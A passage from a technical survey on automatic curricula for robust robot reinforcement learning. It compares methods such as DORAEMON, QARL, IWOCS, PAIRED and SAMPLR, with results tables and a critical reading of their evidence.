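When Tiboni and colleagues removed the backup step, the success rate in training fell below α as the distribution grew, whereas the full method kept it close to α. However, the backup step did not always raise the success rate over the full test range. They suspect that a policy sometimes loses the ability to handle difficult parameters after DORAEMON moves back to easier ones.

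### Beta distributions

DORAEMON can use any family of distributions whose entropy and KL divergence are easy to calculate. Tiboni and colleagues mainly used a separate Beta distribution for each parameter. After rescaling the parameter to a number x between 0 and 1, its density is

p(x) ∝ x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1)

The distribution is uniform when a = b = 1. Training starts with a = b = 100, which gives a narrow peak in the middle of the range, with a standard deviation of 3.5% of the range. For the half cheetah's torso, whose mass can range from 0.32 to 12.4, this means a mean of about 6.36 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Unequal values of a and b shift the distribution towards one end, so training can favour low friction, for example.

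Because the parameters vary independently, these distributions cannot exclude only one bad combination. If a robot can handle a heavy load on a rough floor and a light load on a slippery floor, but not a heavy load on a slippery floor, DORAEMON must either include that last combination or make heavy loads or slippery floors rarer overall.

A Beta distribution also needs lower and upper limits for each parameter. Tiboni and colleagues tried Gaussian distributions, which have no limits, and got similar success rates. For a fair comparison, however, they still redrew values that fell outside the test range.

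### How self-paced learning differs

DORAEMON borrows much of its form from self-paced learning, which Klink and colleagues developed in 2020. Self-paced learning also limits each step and requires good performance along the way, but it moves the training distribution towards a target distribution that the engineer supplies. For a uniform target over a region of volume V,

KL(p ‖ target) = log V − H(p)

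so moving closer to the target is the same as raising the entropy. In this special case, the two objectives coincide.

Self-paced learning also lacks DORAEMON's backup step, so when the success rate falls too low, it keeps training the policy on the current distribution. It normally gives the policy the parameters of its current task, which are not available on a robot. DORAEMON's policy instead receives its five most recent states and actions, and only the critic receives the true parameters. When Tiboni and colleagues added the history and the critic's access to the parameters to self-paced learning one at a time, the history alone sometimes made training worse, but it was particularly effective when the critic also received the true parameters.

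*Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) uses self-play, rather than a required success rate, to choose the next environments. An older copy of the policy reaches a goal under default parameters, and the current policy then tries to reach it under changed ones. The program that picks the parameters receives a reward for the extra time the current policy needs, so it learns to pick changes that slow the robot down.

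### Slopes that no policy can manage

Tiboni and colleagues first demonstrated DORAEMON on the cart and slope from the first section, where balancing is possible only up to an angle of arcsin(a_max / F_g). The training distribution starts close to level ground and can grow to 90° in each direction. DORAEMON has to find the limit from successes and failures, without using the formula.

Suppose for simplicity that the distribution stays uniform in the earlier example, where the limit was 30°. At α = 0.9, it can widen to 33° in each direction before more than a tenth of the slopes are impossible. At α = 0.5, it can widen to 60°, and no policy could then succeed in half of all training episodes.

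In the experiment, lower values of α led to more training on impossible slopes, but the policies learned to balance the cart at every feasible angle with every α that Tiboni and colleagues tried. The wasted episodes did little harm in this simple task, but they can matter more in harder ones.

### Six simulated tasks

The main comparison covers six MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds per method. Tiboni and colleagues count an episode as a success if its return exceeds roughly 80% of the return that a policy trained without randomization achieves at nominal parameters.

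| Task | Randomized parameters | Return needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | gravity, pole length | 400 |
| Cart and pole, swing-up | gravity, pole length | 4,200 |
| Hopper | masses, joint damping, friction | 1,600 |
| Walker | masses, limb sizes, friction of each foot | 1,600 |
| Half cheetah | masses, friction | 5,000 |
| Swimmer | masses, limb sizes, viscosity of the fluid | 112 |

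The test score is the success rate over parameters drawn uniformly from the full ranges. DORAEMON scored higher than ADR on all six tasks, and also higher than training on the full ranges from the start. It beat full-range training even where its own distribution eventually became almost uniform, so the final range alone cannot explain that advantage. LSDR settled on distributions of intermediate width. ADR kept widening its ranges, but its results varied much more between seeds.

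Tiboni and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the methods use their episodes. In ADR, each test episode provides data on one end of one parameter's range. LSDR ran 20 extra episodes per parameter at each update, or 160 per update for the half cheetah. DORAEMON adjusts all distributions at once and needs no extra episodes.

On the walker and the swimmer, DORAEMON's success rate fell later in training, probably because training had come to include parameters that made the task very hard or impossible. Tiboni and colleagues therefore kept the policy from each run with the best success rate over the full test ranges, instead of the last one. They tuned each method's settings by the same measure. This makes the published success rates somewhat optimistic for every method, but it affects the ranking less because all the methods had the same advantage.

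### How much failure to allow

Requiring a high success rate during training can hurt transfer. Tiboni and colleagues compared required success rates (α) of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on the hopper, walker and half cheetah. Policies trained with α = 0.9 transferred poorly because the parameter distribution widened so slowly that they saw too little variation. The main experiments all used α = 0.5.

At α = 0.5, at least half of the training episodes must succeed, which keeps the median return at or above the success threshold. The median works better than the mean here because a few very low returns on impossible parameters have little effect on it.

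Tiboni and colleagues also varied the success threshold on the hopper, trying 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. With a lower threshold, lower returns counted as success, and DORAEMON trained on a wider range of parameters. Setting the threshold too low may therefore produce a policy that works across many hopper bodies but moves slowly with all of them.

### Pushing a box with a robot arm

In DORAEMON's real-world test, a seven-joint Franka Panda arm had to push a 10 cm square box to within 3 cm of a target. The policy was not given the position of the box's centre of mass. If the centre of mass is off to one side, a straight push makes the box turn.

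Training in simulation varied 17 parameters: the mass of the box, its friction with the table, the position of its centre of mass, and the damping and friction of each of the arm's seven joints. Each method produced ten policies from different seeds. On the real arm, every policy had one attempt in each of three set-ups, which differed in the box's centre of mass and the table's friction. The results table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which treat each method's 30 attempts as independent.

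| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | 95% interval | Average final distance on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% (18 of 30) | 42–75% | 2.7 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% (14 of 30) | 30–64% | 7.4 cm |
| ADR | 30% | 27% (8 of 30) | 14–44% | 4.2 cm |
| No randomization | 15% | 13% (4 of 30) | 5–30% | 8.1 cm |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% (0 of 30) | 0–11% | 23.3 cm |

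The intervals for DORAEMON and LSDR overlap widely. If both methods were equally good, a difference of at least four successes in either direction would occur about 37% of the time, so the real-world test does not show which is better.

The attempts are also not independent, because each policy made three. In the extreme case, if every policy either always succeeded or always failed, 30 attempts would provide no more information than ten. DORAEMON's interval would then run from 31% to 83%, and only its lead over the full-range method would remain clear. The simulated results support the same ranking and come from 10,000 episodes per method, but they also use ten policies per method.

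The ranking of ADR and LSDR also depends on the measure. LSDR's policies succeeded more often, but ADR's left the box closer to the target on average. LSDR's distances varied widely, which suggests a mixture of good pushes and large misses.

Training on the full range probably failed because the policy almost never got an easy episode to learn from. High joint friction makes it hard for the arm to begin pushing at all, so the growing distributions started with joint friction around 0.1. The full range ran from 0.03 to 3, and when the simulator draws all seven joint values uniformly from it, only about one episode in 2,500 has every joint below 1.

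The comparison does not include a moderate, hand-tuned fixed range, which is what DORAEMON would replace in practice. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made that comparison on a different problem, controlling a laser whose exact dynamics are not given to the policy. DORAEMON performed about as well as hand-tuned uniform ranges. On this evidence, it reduces manual work but is not clearly more robust than a well-chosen range.

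### Newer ways to widen the range

*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces simple distributions with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a much more flexible distribution. This distribution can exclude bad combinations of parameters. It could, for instance, include heavy loads and slippery floors but leave out the two together. The network is trained to sample parameters more often where the policy earns a high reward, while an entropy term keeps the distribution broad. Curtis and colleagues report that this produced more robust policies than simpler learned distributions did on six simulated tasks and one real one.

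When many parameters widen at once and the policy starts to fail, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. *HORIZON* (2026) addresses this by sorting the variations into seven groups, including contact conditions, body inertia, shifts in the centre of mass and outside disturbances. Its focused mode widens one group while keeping the others at their latest ranges. This mode makes failures easier to trace, but it cannot adjust all parameters in a single update as DORAEMON can. The main test moves all seven groups beyond realistic values at the same time.

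Simple threshold rules like ADR's remain in use. In *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robots for dexterous manipulation, the mass of an object can vary from 0.5 to 3 times its nominal value and its static friction from 0.5 to 1.2. The ranges widen towards these limits whenever the recent success rate exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the limits in advance, so success determines only how quickly training reaches them. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes the choice of ranges as still largely empirical.

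### Disturbances that grow with what the policy can absorb

A success threshold does not suit every control problem. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to assist the conventional controller of a six-joint arm. The controller includes a disturbance observer, which estimates unexpected torques from the arm's motion and cancels them. The observer filters out changes faster than about 1.8 Hz to avoid reacting to sensor noise. The policy adds a torque meant to cancel whatever the observer misses.

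The curriculum depends on how much of this remaining disturbance the policy removes. With d for the true disturbance, d_obs for the observer's estimate and d_policy for the policy's correction, Kim and colleagues calculate

ratio = ‖d − (d_obs + d_policy)‖ / ‖d − d_obs‖

averaged over each episode. A ratio of 1 means that the policy does not help, and 0 means that it cancels everything the observer missed. If the ratio stays below 0.75, training moves on to wider ranges. If it rises above 0.92, training returns to the previous stage. Between these values, the ranges stay the same.

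If the observer leaves an error of 1 N·m and the policy reduces it to 0.7 N·m, the ratio is 0.7, so the ranges widen. If the stronger disturbances then leave an error of 2 N·m, which the policy reduces to 1.4 N·m, the ratio is still 0.7. A fixed limit of 1 N·m on the remaining error would stop the curriculum here, even though the policy still removes the same share of the disturbance.

The frequency range of an oscillating torque grows in this way up to 2.5 Hz, and the range of loads on the gripper grows up to 3 kg. Each wider range contains the previous one, so training still includes easy cases. Joint friction also varies from episode to episode, but its distribution stays fixed during training.

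The policy transferred to the real arm without further training. With an oscillating torque applied and a 500 g weight attached, the average tracking error fell from 25.7 to 18.5 mm on a circular path and from 27.8 to 23.1 mm on a figure-eight, over ten trials each. The weight was well within the training range. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues shook the base of the arm, which they had not done in training, and the error in the shape of the path fell by 38%.

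The baseline in these tests was the same controller without the learned policy. Kim and colleagues also trained versions without their limit on the policy's torque and without part of the network that identifies disturbances, and both changes made the results worse. They did not train a version with the full ranges from the start, so the curriculum's contribution is unknown.

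## Choosing harder environments by adversary strength, worst-case search or regret

ADR and DORAEMON make training harder by widening the parameter ranges. A curriculum can also strengthen an adversary, search for the parameters at which the current policy does worst, or pick environments in which a second agent does much better than the policy. Test returns in this section are undiscounted.

### QARL: an adversary that starts with poor aim

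In RARL, the adversary may learn to knock the robot over long before the policy learns to walk. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduced Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL) to avoid this. Its adversary pushes almost at random early in training and aims better as the policy improves.

QARL adds the entropy H of both players, a measure of how random their actions are, to the RARL objective:

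max over π, min over ν: J(π, ν) + β·H(π) − α·H(ν)

Here J is the discounted return, π the policy and ν the adversary. The weights α and β are called temperatures. The adversary minimizes the whole expression, so it gains from a lower return and also from more random pushes. Its best strategy is to apply force f in state s with probability

ν(f | s) ∝ exp(−Q(s, f) / α)

where Q(s, f) is the expected return after that force. As α approaches zero, the adversary always applies the most damaging force, as in RARL. Game theorists call the solution at higher temperatures a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

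Suppose the adversary can choose between two pushes, one of which lowers the expected return slightly more than the other. The table shows how often it chooses the more damaging push.

| Temperature α | Returns differ by 0.05 | Returns differ by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 73% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the published settings, the average temperature starts at 0.05 and the target is 0.001. At 0.05, the first adversary chooses almost at random only between pushes with very similar effects, although Reddi and colleagues describe it as completely irrational.

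### How the temperature falls

QARL draws the temperature from a gamma distribution p(α) and regularly updates this distribution by solving

minimize KL(p_new ‖ target) subject to E[J] ≥ ξ and KL(p_new ‖ p) ≤ ε

The target distribution is concentrated near a temperature of zero. The threshold ξ is the lowest acceptable return, and ε limits the size of each step. The optimization problem has the same form as in self-paced learning, with the adversary's temperature in place of the physical parameters. Like DORAEMON, QARL estimates the return under p_new by reweighting episodes it has already collected. When the return drops below ξ, the temperature stays the same or rises again.

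With ε = 0.5, moving from the initial distribution to the target takes at least about 13 updates. Reddi and colleagues found that a much smaller ε left the adversary too random at the end of training, while a much larger one changed the adversary faster than the policy could adapt. After initial tuning, they used 0.5 on every task.

The threshold is only 5 for the hopper, where a lower return means a catastrophically poor policy, and 10 for the walker and the half cheetah. It therefore protects against collapse but does not require good performance. DORAEMON's success thresholds are much stricter.

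### Fifteen control problems

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with plain SAC and four adversarial methods on 15 MuJoCo control problems, using ten seeds. They measured robustness by running the trained policies without an adversary and with changed properties such as mass and friction. The table shows percentage changes relative to SAC.

| Method | Curriculum | Robustness | Ordinary performance |
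|---|---|---|---|
| QARL | falling temperature | +49% | +4% |
| MixedNE-LD | none, but noisy updates to escape poor solutions | +20% | −17% |
| CAT | force rises on a fixed schedule | +12% | −18% |
| RARL | none | +10% | −6% |
| Force Curriculum | force rises while return stays above ξ | −3% | −15% |

The comparison with Force Curriculum is the most informative, because that method uses the same threshold and kind of update as QARL but adjusts the adversary's maximum force instead of its temperature. Force Curriculum was less robust than SAC, so an automatic curriculum is not enough by itself to improve robustness. This is possibly because a low force limit prevents the policy from experiencing strong pushes early in training, whereas a high temperature allows strong pushes from many directions. OpenAI's finding that random disturbances transferred better than a trained adversary fits this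 explanation.

CAT is a less direct comparison because it differs from QARL in both its schedule and its adversary. Its force limit stays at zero for the first 40 of 200 training iterations, then rises linearly to its maximum at iteration 160. Its adversary disturbs the policy's own motor commands instead of pushing on the body, and it finds each disturbance by a short gradient search instead of training a neural network. The gap between 12% and 49% therefore does not isolate the benefit of adapting the schedule. Reddi and colleagues did test QARL with a linear temperature schedule, but on only two locomotion tasks.

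The percentages could also be misleading if they are averages of the changes on individual tasks, because a task on which SAC earns almost nothing can dominate the average. Tripling the return on one such task would add 13 percentage points to the average over 15 tasks, even if the returns on the other 14 stayed the same.

QARL still needs a maximum force for each task, because the temperature controls only how well the adversary uses that force. Reddi and colleagues set the maximum to 0.0005 for a two-link pendulum, 1.0 for the hopper and 10 for a running four-legged robot.

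In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind at it from the side. The QARL policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the others, and it could withstand four times the wind force used in training. RARL converged to a policy that did not solve the maze.

### Later evidence on adaptive adversaries

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) supports adapting the training schedule to the policy's progress. On the hopper, half cheetah and ant, raising the probability of a disturbance linearly during training led to overfitting to disturbed conditions and worse performance in normal ones. Adjusting the probability according to the policy's performance reduced this loss. The tests covered normal conditions, random disturbances and adversarial disturbances, so they don't directly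 measure robustness to changes in mass or friction.

In their 2026 tests, Wu and colleagues trained new adversaries against finished policies, and the results are less favourable to QARL. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations for QARL and RARL over five seeds.

| Task | QARL | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 254 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper, standing | 145 ± 196 | 153 ± 112 |
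| Half cheetah, running | 293 ± 42 | 268 ± 52 |
| Cart and pole, balancing | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |

QARL leads on two tasks and RARL on the other two, and every gap is smaller than its standard error. Four tasks with five seeds are too few to rule out a real advantage, but the results don't suggest a large one.

This test also measures something different from robustness to changed parameters. On the cart and pole, QARL earned 498 of a possible 500 points against the new adversary, but averaged 295 when Wu and colleagues varied the physical parameters. The adversary's force is limited to 0.005 on this task, so withstanding it is much easier than balancing a different pole.

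### IWOCS: solving one bad case at a time

Zouitine and colleagues introduced Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS) in 2024. It alternates between finding bad parameters and solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem at those parameters, which avoids a simultaneous game.

1. Train a default policy on randomly drawn parameters.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the parameters at which the current policy earns the lowest return.
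3. Train a new specialist with SAC at those parameters only, and add it to the list.
4. Combine all specialists on the list into a new policy.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the search finds no worse parameters than those already on the list, or when the training budget runs out.

The policy and the adversary never learn at the same time, so they cannot drive each other away from a solution as they can in RARL.

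In each state, each specialist's critic predicts the return from that specialist's action. The combined IWOCS policy takes the action with the lowest predicted return, which amounts to assuming the worst parameters on the list.

This rule can fail because a critic's prediction can be badly wrong in states its specialist never visited. Each specialist therefore also learns to predict the next state. At each step, IWOCS excludes any specialist whose prediction of the current state was too far off. If it excludes all of them, it uses the default policy.

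The safeguard also gives IWOCS some ability to infer the parameters. A specialist trained with a light torso will mispredict the motion of a heavy one, so IWOCS tends to exclude specialists whose parameters do not fit the robot. IWOCS is therefore not strictly memoryless, although it looks back only one step.

The theory behind IWOCS assumes that an adversary can choose the dynamics separately for every state and action. A hopper's torso has the same mass in every state, so the MuJoCo tasks violate this assumption, as Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge. Even when the assumption holds, they do not prove that IWOCS finds the best worst-case policy.

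### How much the worst-case search adds

With a grid search in step 2, IWOCS had the highest worst-case return on 7 of 11 tasks. Its average normalized score was 2.04, on a scale where M2TD3 scores 1. With a search algorithm that also works for many parameters, its average was 1.88. These averages include the inconsistent units described earlier, so raw returns are a better guide.

Readers can also use the published search paths to separate the default policy from the later rounds. The table shows worst-case returns for uncertainty sets of two parameters.

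| Body | M2TD3 | Domain randomization with TD3 | IWOCS's default policy | IWOCS with grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,130 | 1,640 | 500 | 2,270 |
| Half cheetah | 2,610 | 2,120 | 1,570 | 3,020 |
| Hopper | 533 | 468 | 3,350 | 3,358 |
| Humanoid | 65,000 | 73,100 | 56,700 | 66,200 |
| Walker | 3,140 | 2,310 | 3,770 | 4,100 |

IWOCS has its largest lead over M2TD3 on the hopper, but its worst-case search contributed almost nothing there. The default policy, trained with domain randomization, already had a worst-case return of 3,350. The base algorithm explains part of the lead, since IWOCS builds on SAC and M2TD3 builds on TD3. Even plain SAC, trained only at nominal parameters, reached 1,400 on this task.

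Elsewhere, the search nearly doubled the worst-case return on the half cheetah and more than quadrupled it on the ant. It added about 9% on the walker, where the default policy was already ahead of M2TD3.

For each task, all ten runs have the same worst-case parameters and return listed for the default policy, so they apparently share one default policy. The published standard errors therefore leave out the variation between default policies. On the hopper, where the result depends almost entirely on that policy, the figure of 3,358 is nearly a single-seed result.

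The training budgets of IWOCS and M2TD3 are also not fully comparable, because the IWOCS budget excludes the search. Zouitine and colleagues limited the training of all IWOCS policies together to four or five million steps, the same as for M2TD3. With the published settings, each round of the scalable search runs another 600 episodes for each of ten candidate thresholds in the safeguard. At up to 1,000 steps per episode, this adds up to six million steps per round. Computing time roughly doubled compared with plain SAC, for example from 20 to 38 hours on the hopper.

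### Why IWOCS struggles on the ant

IWOCS fails most clearly on the ant. With two varied parameters, its return was 2,270 with grid search and 900 with the scalable search, compared with 4,130 for M2TD3. With three, its returns were −690 and −520, compared with about 100 for M2TD3.

Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the wide ranges of mass and friction are the cause, because an ant with almost no mass and friction moves chaotically and produces misleading training data. Friction cannot be the reason, since the ant's uncertainty sets vary only the masses of the torso and front legs. Very low mass remains plausible, because a front leg's mass can fall to a quarter of its nominal value.

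Short training may be another cause, since each specialist trains for only 800,000 steps. After the first round on the two-parameter ant, the return at the parameters used in that round ranged from 30 to 5,130 across the ten runs. A method that builds its policy from specialists cannot work well if some of them fail at the parameters they trained on.

### PAIRED: a second agent to estimate regret

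If the uncertainty set includes an impossible setting, a search for the lowest return will find it, and training there will achieve nothing. Choosing environments by regret avoids this problem, but it requires an estimate of the best attainable return.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three networks: the policy, the second agent, and an adversary that sets the environment. The policy and the second agent each run several episodes in the same environment, and PAIRED calculates

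estimated regret = best return of the second agent − average return of the policy

The adversary and the second agent learn to increase this estimate, and the policy learns to reduce it. Both agents fail in an impossible environment, so the estimate is close to zero and the adversary gains nothing from choosing that environment.

An invented example with four floors shows the difference.

| Friction | Policy's return | Second agent's return | Estimated regret |
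|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2,800 | 2,300 |
| 0.8 | 3,000 | 3,100 | 100 |

A pure adversary would choose friction 0.05, where no policy can walk. PAIRED's adversary would choose 0.5, the easier of the two floors where the policy fails now but could learn to walk. Once the policy can handle that floor, regret there shrinks and the adversary would move to 0.3. PAIRED thus produces a curriculum without a success threshold.

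### PAIRED on changed mass and friction

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED mainly on mazes, but also on the hopper, where an adversary applied extra torque to each joint. The adversary's strength grew from 10% to 100% of the agent's own over 300 training iterations and had no further limit after that. The baseline policy trained against a pure adversary with the same strength. Once that adversary reached full strength, the baseline's return fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's policy kept learning.

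The researchers then tested both policies, without further training, over a grid of masses and friction coefficients. PAIRED's policy was more robust. They reported this result as heat maps, without an average.

This is good evidence that regret protects training from an overly strong adversary, but weak evidence that PAIRED beats other ways of preparing for changed mass. An adversary as strong as the robot's own motors can cancel every torque, so the baseline had little chance of succeeding. The test did not include domain randomization or an adversary with a well-chosen force limit. PAIRED also used the hand-set schedule for the first 300 iterations.

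The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the second agent's skill. If both agents fail on a slippery floor that a better policy could cross, the estimated regret is zero and training skips that floor. The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the agents. Jiang (2023) found in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that PAIRED often produced simple simulated race tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

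Robust Prioritized Level Replay, a later method, does not use a second agent. It keeps a list of the environments where the critic's predictions were most wrong, using large prediction errors as a sign of high regret. In each episode, it either trains on an environment from this list or draws a new one at random and scores it without training on it.

### When a curriculum distorts how often conditions occur

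Any curriculum changes how often each condition appears in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that this can make the policy worse, a problem they call curriculum-induced covariate shift. In their main example, a car drives on roads that are occasionally icy, and the driver cannot see the ice. If the curriculum concentrates on icy roads, the policy learns to drive as if ice were common, which is too slow in good weather.

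In a simpler task, an agent must choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points when it is, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. The banana is the better choice because always choosing it earns 3.0 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. The apple becomes better if it is correct more than 77% of the time, so a curriculum that makes the apple correct 80% of the time teaches the policy the wrong choice for the real task.

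The shift does no harm if the policy can infer the hidden condition from its history and the curriculum still covers every condition that occurs in use. Once a policy has identified the mass of its load, its best action no longer depends on how common that mass is, as it does for a memoryless policy. For the block on the rail, with masses spread evenly from 1 to 9 kg, the best fixed braking was 22.4. A curriculum that favours heavy blocks and raises the average mass to 7.5 kg increases the best fixed braking to 27.4, which slows the light blocks further.

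### SAMPLR and the icy tracks

The obvious remedy is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition, which the simulator samples at its true frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding, and its drawback is that the policy rarely trains on ice.

Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the policy learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state, redraws the hidden ice according to the true probabilities given what the car has experienced so far, and applies the policy's action. The policy learns from the resulting reward and next state. It therefore visits the situations that icy tracks lead to, but the outcomes it learns from there reflect the true probability of ice.

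In the main experiment, each tile of a simulated race track was icy with probability q. Friction on an icy tile was zero, so the car could neither accelerate nor brake. q varied between tracks, with an average of 0.06. Under this distribution, q is at least 0.2 on 3.5% of tracks and at least 0.4 on about one in 2,100. The researchers trained each method for five million steps and tested it on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows mean returns over ten runs, with standard errors.

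| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomization | Level replay | Level replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the true distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

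SAMPLR did best on very icy tracks without losing performance under the true distribution. Its lead was clear at 40% and 60% ice, but at 20% it led naive grounding by only about 1.5 standard errors, and at 80% every method did badly.

Uncorrected level replay did worst in every row because it chose ice-free tracks too often. Returns are higher on those tracks, so more return can be lost there, which raised the regret estimates. A regret-based curriculum can therefore give a policy too little training in the conditions it is meant to handle, because those conditions offer less reward.

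SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any state, which most physics simulators allow. It also needs the true distribution of the hidden condition. Weather records might supply this for ice, but engineers often have no such data for a robot's future loads or joint wear, so they would have to guess a distribution instead of a range.

*DRED* (data-regularised environment design; Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) trains a generative model on a set of example environments and restricts the curriculum to environments that this model produces. This keeps training close to realistic conditions without an explicit distribution, but it requires representative examples. The experiments test navigation on grids rather than changes in physical parameters.

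### When regret cannot fall any further

Some regret is unavoidable, because a policy can't prepare perfectly for something it cannot observe. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that a regret-based curriculum can get stuck on environments where this happens. In the paper's example, some mazes have a T-junction with the goal hidden on one side. The agent earns 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1. Other mazes are fully solvable, but their reward is 0.9, so their regret can never exceed 0.9. The curriculum therefore keeps choosing T-junction mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, instead of mazes it could still master.

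The same can happen with physical parameters. The fixed controller for the block on the rail cannot be ideal at both 1 kg and 9 kg. A curriculum that picks the environments with the highest regret would keep choosing those two masses, even if the policy could still improve on other environments, such as sloping rails that it can recognize.

Beukman and colleagues solve the problem in stages. They first find a policy with the lowest possible maximum regret. They then keep its behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the environments chosen so far, and minimize the maximum regret over the remaining environments. They repeat this step for the environments still left. The maximum regret never rises, and the policy can keep improving in the remaining environments. In their experiments, this method clearly outperformed ordinary regret-based training when much of the regret was unavoidable.

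Recent methods mostly change how the curriculum finds or scores environments. *TRACED* (2025) proposes a new regret estimate and describes several other methods. ACCEL makes small changes to environments that previously had high regret. CENIE also favours environments that lead to unfamiliar states and actions, and ADD uses regret to steer a diffusion model that generates environments.

These search methods are most useful when an environment has many parts, such as the walls of a maze. If only mass and friction vary, a grid of 100 points covers them fairly well, so difficult parameters are easy to find.

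## Why the order of training environments matters, and what still has to be tuned

Several of the curricula described so far did better than training on the full range of parameters from the start. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gradually widening the parameter ranges produced good policies sooner than training on any of four fixed ranges. DORAEMON beat full-range training even where its training distribution ended up almost uniform. There are at least four possible reasons, and each leads to different advice about what to tune. Returns in this section are undiscounted.

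### Four possible explanations

Easy environments may give an untrained policy some successes to learn from. Suppose the policy succeeds in 1 of 500 episodes across a wide range of parameters, but in 1 of 10 near the nominal values. A batch of 240 episodes from the wide range then has a 62% chance of containing no successes, while a batch from the narrow range contains about 24. If this is why curricula work, they should help most on hard tasks.

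A curriculum may also help because each solution is a good starting point for the next search. This can change the final policy only if training can get stuck at a poor solution. That can't happen with the block on the rail, because the average cost has a single minimum. For masses from 1 to 9 kg, training settles on the same braking whether it begins with light blocks, heavy blocks or a mixture. A walking robot has many poor solutions where training can get stuck, such as standing still to avoid falling, so small steps between environments should work better than large ones.

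Some curricula exclude parameter settings at which every policy fails. If that is their only advantage over training on a fixed range, the advantage should disappear once engineers remove those settings from the range.

A policy trained with a curriculum may outperform another policy only because its training data were more varied. If so, training on the same environments in random order should work just as well.

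### Ablations that would separate them

The most informative ablation trains a new policy from the start on the final distribution the curriculum reached, for the same number of steps as the full curriculum. A second useful run trains on every parameter setting the curriculum drew, but in shuffled order. A third trains at nominal parameters until the policy works, then switches straight to the final distribution. The table shows how each run should compare with the full curriculum if only one explanation were true.

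| Explanation | Final distribution from the start | Same settings, shuffled | Nominal parameters, then a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early learning signal | worse | similar, if enough settings are easy | similar |
| Nearby starting points | worse | worse | worse, if the jump is large |
| No impossible parameters | similar | similar | similar |
| More varied data | similar, if the distribution is broad | similar | similar |

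OpenAI's comparison comes closest to the main ablation because its fixed ranges came from different stages of a curriculum. Policies learned more slowly on those ranges, so neither variety nor the absence of impossible parameters fully explains the result. DORAEMON's lead over full-range training is also evidence against variety as the only explanation, since the full range is the most varied distribution available.

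### Pushes that grow from 50 to 1,000 N

Tidd, Hudson and Cosgun (2020), in *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross five kinds of terrain, with a separate policy for each. At first, the terrain became harder while outside forces steadied the robot's body and guided its joints. These forces then faded, and in the last stage the maximum random push on the body grew from 50 to 1,000 N. The difficulty rose whenever the robot reached the end of the course three times in a row.

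For comparison, one policy trained with pushes of up to 50 N throughout, and another with pushes of up to 1,000 N. All policies then had to cross seven obstacles in a row under pushes of up to 1,000 N. The table shows the average share of the course they covered in 500 trials.

| Terrain | Small pushes throughout | Large pushes throughout | Growing pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 45.9% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
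| Gaps | 17.8% | 18.0% | 35.7% |
| Hurdles | 28.5% | 21.3% | 28.6% |
| Stairs | 31.6% | 22.7% | 45.6% |
| Steps | 21.7% | 9.4% | 24.5% |

Growing pushes beat constant large ones on all five terrains, although both ended with the same range of pushes. On hurdles, stairs and steps, training with constant large pushes left the robot worse at handling large pushes than training with small ones did. This fits the early-signal explanation, because a robot that keeps getting knocked over learns little about stairs. Nearby starting points may also have helped, but Tidd and colleagues did not test a sudden jump to 1,000 N after the robot had learned to walk. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the narrow leads of growing pushes over small ones on hurdles and steps may be due to chance.

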